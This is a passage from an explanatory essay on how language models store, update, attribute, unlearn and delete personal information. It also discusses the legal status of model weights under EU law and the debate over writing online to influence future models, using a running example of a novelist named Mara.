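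CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes that decision when new information arrives. It looks for older memories that the information might affect, including those on other subjects, and marks each one as current, out of date, replaced or uncertain. The model can then treat only the current memories as true when it answers a question. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. On ordinary requests, however, it did worse than Gemini, so correct labels did not ensure that the model acted on them.

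Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the system is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but the user could be on holiday. Similarly, a broken leg heals, so the system should set aside the memory about cycling for a few months but keep it. In both cases, asking the user a short question would be better than silently correcting the memory in either direction.

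### Records that disagree and are all true

Replacing old notes with new ones works only if the newest note is right. In *MemConflict*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate real changes from two cases where replacement fails. In the first, a later remark wrongly contradicts a stable fact, as when Mara jokes that she would kill for a steak. In the second, two preferences both hold, but under different conditions. The six memory systems they tested had different strengths across these cases, and all kinds of conflict became harder to handle as histories grew longer. A system could also give the right answer without finding the memory that supported it.

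Sometimes the records don't settle the matter at all. Yang and colleagues wrote 541 cases about 40 invented people in which several answers are reasonable:

- In 193 cases, a preference depends on a circumstance that the request leaves out. Mara might want blunt comments on a first draft but only corrections on a final proof, and then send a chapter without saying which it is.
- In 121 cases, a habit keeps changing back and forth. She might give up fish every January and return to it by March.
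- In 227 cases, sources disagree and nobody has said which one counts. Her note might say she eats no meat while her grocery orders include ham, perhaps for a guest.

Because no single answer is correct, the researchers graded whether a model noticed the conflict, explained it, showed suitable confidence, asked for the missing information and stayed faithful to the records. Even with every relevant memory in the input, the five models were better at recognising a conflict than at adjusting their advice or asking a useful question. When memory systems had to extract the memories from conversations first, they often kept the topic but lost the time, the circumstances or the source. Without those details, the notes "eats fish" and "gave up fish" contradict each other and no longer show the January pattern.

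Fixed rules also did poorly, including cautious ones that treat every conflict alike. The researchers' method varies the response to suit the case, using options such as a conditional answer, a question, a delay or an easily reversed trial. For Mara's chapter, the assistant could ask whether it is a draft or a proof. For dinner in February, it could offer one recipe with fish and one without.

These conflicts are a particular problem for records stored in a model's weights. Dated notes can preserve both sides of a disagreement, but a model trained on the same statements may give sometimes one answer and sometimes the other, as in Pham and colleagues' experiment with contradictory biographies. Its answers may not show which statement came later.

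### Letting stored facts fade

Many facts expire without any new remark to replace them. If Mara says she has a cold, she is unlikely to announce three weeks later that it has gone. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh designed an adapter in which facts fade at different rates. It works with a fixed Qwen model of 1.7 billion weights, and its matrix *B* has 32 columns. Each kind of fact uses two of them, which allows 496 different pairs. As time passes, the system shrinks each column:

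*B*_i ← *B*_i · e^(−Δ*t*/τ_i)

Here Δ*t* is the number of days that have passed and τ_i is the column's time constant. After 30 days, a trace with a 25-day constant keeps e^(−30/25), or about 30%, of its strength, while one with a 1,600-day constant keeps e^(−30/1600), or about 98%. The table covers the five constants the system can choose.

| Time constant | Strength left after 30 days | Strength left after one year |
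|---|---|---|
| 25 days | 30% | Almost none |
| 100 days | 74% | 3% |
| 400 days | 93% | 40% |
| 1,600 days | 98% | 80% |
| 20,000 days | 99.9% | 98% |

A small controller determines whether to store each new fact, how strongly, and with which constant. If Mara repeats a fact, further training strengthens that fact's trace. A second adapter reads the traces and outputs "Unknown" when the relevant one is too weak.

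The researchers compared this with standard ways of training an adapter on one fact after another. EWC and PCGrad are meant to stop new training from damaging what a model learned before. The test used simulated users over several years and included questions about facts that were still valid and facts that had expired.

| Method | Valid facts recalled | Expired facts answered "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
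| Plain LoRA | 51% | 0% |
| EWC | 50% | 0% |
| PCGrad | 82% | 0% |
| Separate decay for each fact | 68% | 59% |

With the standard methods, the model never withheld an expired fact. Teaching it to answer "Unknown" did not fix this by itself. When the researchers kept the second adapter but stored every fact at the same low strength, the system withheld at most 22% of expired facts in any category. When they stored the facts more strongly, it withheld at most 1%.

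The researchers helped the version in the table by giving it a perfect rule for where to store each kind of fact. It recalled only 33% of stable facts, such as a person's profession, while they were true. This was mainly because facts share columns, so a passing remark could give a shorter time constant to a column that also held the profession. Reserving extra columns for stable facts raised recall to 70% but doubled the adapter's size from 11 to 22 megabytes.

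Retrieval can also expire facts, but the difficulty of knowing how long a fact will hold limits both approaches. On an overall score that weights five kinds of fact equally, the decaying adapter reached 0.56 when it had to learn where to store each fact. Retrieval with similar compute reached 0.50, or 0.55 with extra training. When the researchers supplied the true lifetimes, retrieval reached 0.64, and 0.82 with a much larger model. A fact's wording explained only 36% of the variation in how stable facts were. A person's history helps predict how long a fact will last, but Mara knows better than any controller whether giving up fish is a January experiment or a permanent decision.

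Storing a fact durably therefore doesn't keep it accurate. PCGrad was the best at keeping facts, but it achieved only lasting storage. Decay can instead weaken a fact that is still true. If she mentions a peanut allergy once and the controller picks the 1,600-day constant, the trace falls to 40% after four years, though the allergy is as dangerous as ever. With a dated note, a system doesn't have to choose between keeping outdated facts and weakening true ones. It can keep the note at full strength, check its age and ask her whether it still holds.

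## Controllability: inspecting, correcting and deleting a record's effect

Control over a record involves five acts: consenting to its use, seeing what a system holds, correcting it, limiting where it applies and removing it. The table shows who can perform each one when Mara uses a company's assistant. If she instead runs an open model on her own computer, she can do most of what the table assigns to the provider, but she can't afford to repeat the model's pretraining.

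| Act | Pretraining data, or fine-tuning data pooled from many people | Adapter trained only on Mara | Memory store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The provider decides, though Mara can sometimes opt out | Mara, if the service asks her | Mara, through settings |
| See | The provider can search the training data, but nobody can list what the weights hold | Mara can read the examples if the service shows them, but nobody can read the adapter | Mara, as far as the product shows it |
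| Correct | Nobody can do this reliably | The provider, by training again on corrected examples | Mara |
| Limit | The provider, by filtering answers | Mara or the provider, by choosing when to load it | Mara can state limits, but the model may ignore them |
| Remove | The provider, by training again without the record | Whoever stores the file | Mara deletes the note, and the provider has to delete other copies |

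### Consent to training

Mara can use a file on her website to ask crawlers not to copy the site. Crawlers can ignore this request, and it doesn't apply to a magazine's reprint of her essay.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let people with personal accounts turn off training on future chats, under terms published in 2025. When Anthropic asked existing users to accept its new terms that August, training was on by default. Users who later turned it off kept their stored chats out of future training runs, but Anthropic did not remove those chats' influence from models it had already trained.

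People also care how a system learns about them. After the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate six personalisation methods for usefulness, comfort and sense of autonomy. Methods that use explicit judgements, such as ratings of answers, averaged 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer what people want. Inferences from physiological responses and psychological characteristics scored lowest. Chat history scored in between because people found it useful but felt it gave them less autonomy.

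These participants had volunteered for a study built on explicit ratings, which may have made them favour that method. The survey also covers little of what happens to the information afterwards. Personalised fine-tuning learns from ratings, which people find acceptable, but stores the result in vectors they can't read.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

Mara can read a list of notes, but she can't read a model's weights that way. Asking the model what it has stored about her is a poor substitute, because it may invent an answer or leave something out.

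Another approach starts from an answer and searches for the training text behind it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds word-for-word matches between an open model's answer and the model's full training data of 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. If the answer contains an unusual sentence from Mara's page, a match can confirm that the page was in the training data. It can't show that the page caused the answer, because the model might have learned the sentence from a review that quoted her. Finding no match doesn't rule out influence either, since a model can learn a fact from a page and reword it. The method also needs the complete training data, which most companies don't publish.

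Influence methods address causation more directly. They estimate whether the model would still give an answer if the developer removed a document and trained again. A common formula is

score(*d*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*)

where ∇*L*(*d*) describes how the loss on document *d* changes with each weight, and ∇*L*(*q*) does the same for the answer. The score is high when a change to the weights that lowers the loss on the document also lowers the loss on the answer. *H* adjusts for how sharply the training loss curves in different directions.

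Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested such methods on a model they had fine-tuned on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's success to nearly zero. Plain word matching did well throughout because the facts used distinctive terms.

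Part of the problem is that the usual loss changes little for tokens the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the right token a probability of 99%, the formula multiplies that token's contribution by 0.01, even if the token states the fact in question. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found across several methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

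These tests used a small fine-tuning dataset. The full calculation takes too much compute for a pretraining corpus, so the system described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead retrieves passages whose internal representations resemble the answer's. The paper calls this a proxy for influence, not a causal account. For now, tracing can give Mara evidence that a developer used her page, but rarely proof that the page produced a particular answer.

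### Correcting a record and limiting its use

People do edit records they can read. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of ideal AI behaviour from two years earlier. Although 92% agreed that the descriptions still fitted, 46.8% made changes, usually small ones.

Correcting what a model has learned in training is much harder. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and that blocking it would also block other information about the person. If a model gets Mara's diet wrong, she can save a note that corrects it in her own conversations, but a stranger who asks about her will still get the wrong answer.

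A person can also limit who sees a record. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2026) describes a system that keeps personal records on the user's own device. A large model on the provider's servers drafts part of an answer without seeing the records. A small model on the device can search them. It accepts the draft up to the first word that doesn't suit the user, replaces that word and sends the text back for the large model to continue. The answers reached 90.3–95.7% of the quality the large model achieved when given the records directly.

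The provider still sees the question and the edited answer. If the device changes "chicken" to "mackerel", the provider can guess something about Mara's diet. In simulated attacks, this exchange revealed 1.5–3.5% more than the question alone.

### Unlearning a record from shared weights

The surest way to remove a page's effect from a model is to train the model again without that page. Pretraining costs far too much to repeat for each request, so a provider is more likely to leave the page out of the training data for its next model. People who have downloaded the old model's weights can keep using it.

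Approximate unlearning changes an existing model instead. The developer divides the data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. A typical method minimises

*L* = *L*_retain − λ*L*_forget

so training lowers the error on the retained material and raises it on the rest. The number λ sets the balance. Ideally, the result would behave like a model that had never seen the forget set.

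*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark for making models forget specific people. The researchers fine-tuned models on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. Because the authors were fictional, the researchers could train comparison models that had never seen any data about the ones to be forgotten. None of the four methods tested came close to matching those models without damaging other knowledge. Refusing to answer did not count as forgetting, since a model can decline to give information it still retains.

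Later work has examined whether unlearned knowledge comes back. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a model with 6 billion weights scored 78.9% on the material it was supposed to forget. One unlearning method lowered this to 66–71%, depending on the settings. A single training pass over the same material raised the score back to about 77%. This partly retaught the information, so the recovery alone doesn't prove that the information had stayed in the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) offers stronger evidence, because forgotten content tended to return after fine-tuning on harmless data that did not contain it.

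Compressing a model can undo unlearning. Providers often round a model's weights to fewer possible values (quantisation) to make the model cheaper to run. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that after unlearning, models kept about 13% of the targeted knowledge of BBC news articles at full precision, but about 54% after 4-bit quantisation.

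Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, explain that unlearning often changes weights too little for the changes to remain after quantisation, which rounds the weights. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.021 to 0.023 and quantisation rounds to the nearest 0.01, both values become 0.02 and the change disappears. Abitante and colleagues concentrate the unlearning in an adapter, which makes the changes large enough to last. Wang and colleagues instead simulate rounding during unlearning. With one unlearning method, this reduced the quantised model's score on news it was meant to forget from 51.4 to 34.3, but also reduced its score on news it was meant to keep from 48.2 to 37.2.

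The kind of information matters too. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, taught a model the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then applied five unlearning methods to some of this information. Quantisation restored little of the unlearned information. But an auditor with full access to the weights could recover up to 97% of the supposedly unlearned postcodes from a model that answered ordinary questions about them with nonsense, so a test that only questioned the model would have missed them.

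Xu and colleagues found that a long series of unlearning steps could permanently damage a model's knowledge of both the forgotten and the retained material. A provider with thousands of deletion requests therefore can't assume that a method that works once will keep working.

Maini and colleagues expect most requests to come from people who appear in few documents, and they question what it would mean for a model to forget a president or pop star. But a model has probably retained little about someone as obscure as Mara, so unlearning might barely change the model. There is more to remove about a widely quoted writer, but removing one page would leave the same facts on many others.

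### Removing a separate adapter or module

Removal is much simpler if a person's data never enters the shared weights. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) proposes a design that keeps each user's adapter and other personal settings in one folder of about 2 to 5 megabytes. The service removes a user by deleting their folder.

The researchers compared the system's answers without the folder to those of a system that had never had one, and the answers passed 82–89% of these checks. Schneider and colleagues attribute the failures to random variation, because the two systems run the same code with the same weights. The guarantee therefore comes from the design, and it holds only if the service hasn't also used the person's chats to train a shared model. The tests used four invented users, so they provide little evidence of how well the design would suit real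 people.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to much larger collections. Each data owner trains a separate module alongside a fixed public model, and anyone running the combined model can leave a module out. Adding the modules improved average performance by 41% over the public model alone. A magazine could use this design to withdraw its whole archive, including Mara's essays, but Mara couldn't withdraw just one essay.

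### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record from the start. Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of outcomes *S*, a random procedure *M* must satisfy

*P*(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · *P*(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

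A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 2, including a record can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. If training without the record had a 1% chance of producing a model that reveals Mara's diet, training with it could raise that chance to at most about 7.4%.

Differentially private training caps how much each record can change the weights in one step, then adds random noise. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion weights pretrained this way, with a privacy parameter ε of at most 2. The researchers prompted it with 50-token openings from about a million training samples and detected no memorised continuations, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

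But that guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, not all of a person's records. Mara's 1,500-token page would fill parts of at least two sequences, which raises the limit from 7.4 times to about 55 times. Her million words would fill about 1,270 sequences, which makes the limit too high to offer useful protection. Different pages that state the same fact also count separately.

Differential privacy substantially reduces accuracy. VaultGemma, which was trained with it, scored 11% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for a similar-sized model trained without it. VaultGemma's developers judged it about as useful overall as models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier.

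Fine-tuning has a milder version of the same problem. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained a model on new Wikipedia articles about AI and checked the claims it then generated. Before this training, 32.9% of the model's claims were correct. Training without privacy protection raised the share to 37.7%, while training with differential privacy gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The stricter setting removed the whole benefit, even though its formal limit still allowed a record to make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely. The private models also generated false claims in place of the facts they had failed to learn, and they learned a fact only after it recurred several times.

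Koga and colleagues applied differential privacy to retrieval from a shared collection, such as a hospital's patient records. Their method gives different documents to several copies of a model and combines the copies' predictions for each next token in a vote, with noise added. Every vote uses up some of the privacy allowance, so an answer can stop before it gives the needed information. To save some of the allowance, they held a vote only when the copies' predictions differed from those of a model given no documents. At an ε of about 10, this gave better answers than using no retrieval.

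None of this helps when an assistant reads Mara's own notes to answer her, because she wants her record to change the answer and differential privacy would prevent that.

### Copies that outlast a deleted note

After a note is deleted, its contents may survive in a summary, in the chat where Mara first mentioned her diet, in the provider's logs and backups, or in a copy already used for training. Automatically fading old memories doesn't remove these copies either. A good deletion tool would record which summaries and training sets used each note.

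The terms that providers published in 2025 show how much the remaining period can vary.

| Provider | Usual deletion or retention period | What could last longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deleted chats gone within 30 days | Copies without an identity attached, or kept for security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic | Deleted chats gone within 30 days | Up to five years for chats that users allowed for training and did not delete |
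| Google | Saved Gemini chats deleted after 18 months unless the user changed the setting | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers had read, even if the user deleted them |

A court order can override a provider's deletion terms. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation to preserve new chats ended that September.

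All three companies let people export their chats, and Anthropic and Google have added ways to import memories from other assistants. Importing a memory creates another copy, so Mara would have to delete it in both places. She also has reason to check what she imports, because someone could tamper with a memory store.

### Rights under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Mara the right to obtain her personal data, correct it, object to some uses and have it erased. An organisation normally has a month to respond. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, so she can't use it to remove every unfavourable review of her novel.

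These rights are easiest to apply to a memory store, where the data is readable and linked to an account. They probably also cover a personal adapter, because it relates to one identifiable person, even though that person can't read it. They are harder to apply to shared weights. France's data-protection authority advised developers in 2025 that output filters may be acceptable when retraining would be disproportionate. A filter can stop a model from revealing Mara's address in a chat, but the address may remain in the weights.

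The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data trained it or extract that data by querying it. Authorities must assess this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

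The opinion allows developers to rely on "legitimate interest" instead of consent if the training is necessary for a lawful purpose and people's rights don't outweigh that interest. If the training was unlawful, an authority can fine the developer or order it to erase data or, in serious cases, delete the model.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the legitimate-interest test and refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults. This was an urgent preliminary ruling, so it did not settle the question for other courts.

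### Whether weights contain personal data

Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data. It said training breaks text into fragments and turns them into weights that represent general relationships between tokens. If so, Mara would have rights over the training data and the model's inputs and outputs, but not over the weights. The VaultGemma Team also denies that a model contains a copy of its training data, but accepts that a model can sometimes reproduce that data.

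The opposing argument is that the format doesn't matter if somebody can recover the information. A compressed file contains no readable sentences either, but it can still hold Mara's letters. Hu and colleagues recovered supposedly deleted postcodes, and researchers have extracted nearly complete books from large models. Both results support this view.

Courts have split over a related copyright question, whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they could reproduce. The same month, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the images used in training. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data.

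The technical evidence fits a case-by-case test better than either general claim. A large model may hold recoverable facts about a widely quoted writer but none about Mara. If a developer fine-tuned the same model repeatedly on Mara's letters, it could then hold recoverable facts about her too.

The answer may also depend on who has the model. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data about people can be personal data for one organisation but not for another that has no reasonable means of identifying them. The case did not involve AI, but a similar argument could apply to a company that receives only a model's weights.

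In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of this principle to the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would also confirm that legitimate interest can justify AI training, and would give people an unconditional right to object. It needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the EU's own data-protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the proposed new definition of personal data, which they said would weaken protection. The right to object would be most useful to Mara before training. If she objected afterwards, the developer could leave her page out of the next model but would have no reliable way to remove it from the current one.

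## The argument for writing so that future models learn from you

A few writers want their writing included in training data. Their best-known advocate is the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, whose *You Should Write More Online* argues that people who don't publish are erasing their "facts, values, preferences, goals, identity" from future models. The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar case in a January 2025 Bloomberg column, *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*.

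### Three aims

One aim is to get more useful models. Gwern uploads his code to GitHub with documentation, reasons and examples, so that future models will suit the way he works. He says he would pay to have his website in the training data. As he sees it, every provider is competing to make its models more useful to him, and he only has to do some writing.

Another aim is to influence what models value. Gwern, in the *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), compares writing to voting, where the votes are the tokens a model has to predict. He thinks writing is urgent because later systems may learn largely from text that earlier ones generated, so early human writing could have an outsized effect. Cowen argues more modestly that persuading a model even slightly would extend a writer's reach, because he already asks models far more questions than he asks Google and expects others to do the same.

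The third aim is to be remembered, or even simulated. Cowen points out that most famous thinkers are eventually forgotten, and suggests that a model trained on someone's work could tell their great-grandchildren what they thought. He advises people to write about many subjects, including what upsets them and what they treasure. According to *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, he has published memories from ages four to seven to help future AIs write his biography.

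Gwern expects future systems to recover a person's stable traits from almost any large body of writing, but not what they thought of a particular film, unless they wrote it down. He therefore tries to record preferences and judgements, noting that an AI "cannot eat ice cream for you". *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* recommends writing about surprising tastes and avoiding news and politics, which plenty of others cover. His ideal text is a farmer's account of building a fence, including what broke and what the neighbours said, in an African language that hardly appears online. He calls this advice speculation and accepts that better models may make it pointless. By his standard, Mara's dislike of congratulations is worth recording because it is unusual.

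### Testing the influence argument

The argument that Mara can influence a model's values by publishing has five premises:

1. Developers collect her text.
2. The model learns from it.
3. What the model learns changes how it acts, and not only what it knows about her.
4. The change survives post-training.
5. One person's share of the text is large enough to matter.

A model could remember her without the third premise, but influence requires all five.

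**Collection.** Developers discard most of what they collect. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, reports that filters for things like length, repetition and language cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion. Some sites also block crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5% of the websites examined disallowed the crawler of Common Crawl, a major source of training text. *Apertus* (2025) describes another open model, whose developers removed a site's text from all earlier crawls too if the site had blocked any of several AI crawlers. Under such a policy, a magazine could withdraw Mara's old essays from a future model by changing one file.

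Sometimes nobody at the magazine has made that choice. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) distinguishes site owners who write their own crawler rules from those who copy a file, switch on a setting or just choose a platform. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* (2026) reported that from September 15, new domains on Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, would by default block training crawlers on pages with ads. Blocking could remove a site from search results, because some crawlers collect text for both search and training. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced controls, developed with Apple, Google and Microsoft, that let a site stay in search while disallowing training. Mara can keep her own site open, free and easy to read without logging in, but she can't do that for her publishers' sites.

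A large model may store a fact only if it recurs often enough, so it might learn nothing usable from a few mentions of Mara's tastes. Bloggers' experiences vary. Gwern says that a mentor character called "Gwern" tends to appear when models discuss what they are. The blogger lsusr found that ChatGPT could describe what set his writing apart, but that its posts in his style were "10% me and 90% generic drivel". The description is weak evidence that ChatGPT had learned his style, since it praised his subtlety and humility, which would suit many bloggers.

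**Action.** Training on text about well-behaved AIs made Tice and colleagues' models behave better. But Mara's essays describe her rather than how AIs act, so a model could learn from them that she dislikes congratulations without changing how it treats anyone.

In *Don't write for LLMs, just record everything*, RobertM illustrates the difference with patio11, a blogger who explains how to deal with banks. A model trained on his posts may be able to write an effective letter to a bank. But a customer who has never heard of him benefits only if the model uses that skill without being asked to write like him.

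The form of the writing may matter too. Gwern suspects that fiction has less influence per token because models learn that its claims are true only within the story. For example, they don't advise people who are late for work to travel by the magical fireplaces in *Harry Potter*. *Special Persona Training* offers some support. Its author generated 40,000 stories about angelic beings who always help humanity, and researchers trained a model on them and told it that it was one of these beings. The stories had mildly positive results, but dense, repetitive statements that the beings are good seemed to work better. Mara's essays might therefore affect a model more than her novels.

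**Survival.** That improvement lasted through post-training, but in the trading-voyage experiment a few contrary examples undid most of what a model had learned. So this premise may hold for some of Mara's views but not for others, such as her dislike of congratulations.

**One person's share.** The evidence for this premise comes from a small group of volunteers, studied in *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026). The volunteers had made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia articles, adding sourced passages about animal welfare to pages on subjects such as restaurants, supermarkets and politicians. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights on 118 of these passages and 118 unrelated ones, then estimated how much each passage had influenced the model's predictions. For questions about animal welfare, the volunteers had written all ten of the most influential passages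 in each of five runs. For other questions about the same companies and people, they had written 4 to 6 of the top ten, about what chance would produce.

The volunteers' passages made up half of that training set, though. Brazilek and colleagues, who are affiliated with animal-welfare organisations, estimate that the effect would be only 2 to 5 times weaker in a leading model. Developers give Wikipedia extra weight, and news articles repeat many of the same facts. But their calculation compares one pretraining corpus with another, whereas the experiment's training set had 236 passages. If the 118 volunteer passages average 300 tokens and a model reads each of them nine times, they make up about one in every 47 million tokens of a 15-trillion-token corpus. The comparison passages were about unrelated subjects, so any text on animal welfare might have had the same effect. The experiment also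 measured how well the model predicted text, not what a chatbot would say.

The result suggests that a writer's share of the text on one subject may matter more than their share of the whole corpus. A few sentences about one supermarket's egg policy might be a large part of everything written about that policy. The passages that most consistently ranked highest gave specific commitments, dates and names, while brief statements of opinion ranked highest less consistently. Mara might therefore have more effect on what a model says about a festival in her village than on what it says about how critics should treat writers.

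Writers also have to compete with anyone who can generate text. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron Silverbook released 5,000 AI-generated novels featuring helpful AIs. According to his *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, a $5,000 grant covered part of the cost of the project's roughly 1 billion tokens. Those tokens amount to about 770 times as much text as Mara's million words. None of these experiments tested all five premises together on one person's ordinary writing.

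### Scott Alexander's objections

In *Writing For The AIs*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks whether a good essay in favour of atheism would make future AIs more likely to be atheists. He thinks it probably wouldn't, because religion is too sensitive for companies to leave to the training text, so they will train their models to be neutral. Even if they don't, he argues, the values they do train into a model will also shape its religious opinions.

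One reply is that developers can't have a policy on everything. No company is likely to have a rule about how frankly a model should criticize a second draft, so pretraining text might determine this. But post-training can also affect such matters by accident, for example if raters prefer encouragement. Sean Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, agrees with Alexander, and expects AI companies to take control of the process themselves if text can shape a model's beliefs.

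Alexander also calls his essay a drop in the ocean, since people have been writing about religion for thousands of years. Yet he reports that GPT sometimes answers his questions by referring him to his own posts, and a commenter on Astral Codex Ten argues that this makes him more than a drop. Goedecke's explanation is that training data contains far more discussion of a popular post than copies of it. When he asked GPT-5 about coordination work, it used the term "glue work", which Tanya Reilly had popularised among software engineers. The commenter's argument works for writers whom other people quote, but hardly anyone quotes Mara. Some of GPT's referrals to Alexander's posts may come from web search rather than training.

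Alexander says that if a much more capable model thinks the question through for itself, it will get far beyond anything he could add. So his writing matters only if the model is influenced by good arguments but can't yet produce better ones. One commenter finds that easy to imagine, because an AI could be very good at recognising arguments but less good at inventing them. That gap would shrink as models improve, though his essay could still influence earlier models.

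Gwern's ice cream example suggests a better reply. However intelligent a model is, it can't work out from general principles which flavour somebody likes. This is a reason to write as a way of informing models about the writer, but not as a way of changing their values, because a model could know exactly what Mara wants and still give it no weight.

Dan Kagan-Kans, in The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, says the dispute depends on whether early influence grows with each new model or gets diluted. RobertM expects dilution because the most powerful future systems might train on little human writing, especially if AIs have been doing most of the research. Even if a few of Mara's preferences survived among thousands of others, the resulting world could still be far from one she would like.

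Alexander's last worry is that influencing future models might be wrong even if it were possible. He separates basic principles, such as freedom and fairness, from the tastes and ways of life that people build on them. An AI that consults people about their values must already have some of the basic principles. But he says people shouldn't impose their tastes and ways of life on others. For example, he isn't sure he should get to vote no if everyone in the year 3000 wants to abolish love.

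Kagan-Kans compares writing to voting in an election, which people do even though one vote rarely changes the result. If Mara stays silent, future models will still learn from other people. Another commenter compares each moral essay to a photograph of a city. Someone with photographs from many angles can reconstruct the city and still decide for themselves how to live there. These replies are persuasive if a future AI treats writing as evidence of what different people want, but less so if training simply makes the model share the views it reads most often.

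Mara's wish shows why the difference matters. She wants models to stop congratulating her, but not other people. If a model were to learn from her essays that novelists hate congratulations, her influence would come at the expense of the novelists who enjoy them.

### Personal survival and leaving a mark

RobertM doubts that public writing can make anyone immortal. If people build a superintelligent AI that shares human values, he expects involuntary death to end soon afterwards, so those still alive won't need to be reconstructed from their writing. If the AI doesn't share those values, he thinks writing won't save anyone. Writing would help only people who die before a friendly superintelligence arrives and whose brains aren't adequately preserved.

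In the comments, one reader argues that the patterns a person's writing leaves in a model are almost certainly not that person, but could last as Shakespeare's work has. A model might recognise the writer's name and ideas long after the writer's death. RobertM accepts this for the period before superintelligence. The reader replies that children and statues also have little effect on the far future, and would rather leave a mark on the weights of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 than have a statue.

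Kagan-Kans compares the hope of resurrection to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is worth the sacrifice because the possible reward is infinite. A writer who is never simulated has lost only some time. But he notes that, by the same reasoning, people who would hate to be recreated would have to stop writing altogether. Alexander finds the idea of being recreated unpleasant. He dislikes AI imitations of his style and doesn't want to become an exhibit for later beings to play with.

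A convincing simulation also needs more than published essays. A model given two-hour interviews with people could predict their survey answers fairly well without needing anything they had published.

### Recording everything instead

RobertM instead suggests keeping a private record, by logging keystrokes, taking frequent screenshots and transcribing conversations, and giving it to a model that has already been trained. The model could then remind someone what they had promised to do by Friday, find out whom they had told about a plan, or automate a task they keep repeating. He once spent an hour discussing a piece of software with a colleague, then gave the annotated transcript to a coding assistant, which drew up a plan. He says this was much faster and more accurate than typing everything out.

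For Mara, such a record could include editors' comments, abandoned drafts and her reactions to both.

| | Public writing | Private record |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Any developer may train on it, and anyone's assistant may find it by searching | Only the models and people she gives it to |
| Privacy | Anyone can read it, and she can't reliably take it back | She chooses who sees it, but a thief could get almost everything |
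| Cost | Time to write, with an uncertain effect on later models | Software, storage and deciding what to leave out, with results from current models |
| Who benefits | Readers, AI companies and their users, and possibly Mara | Mainly Mara |

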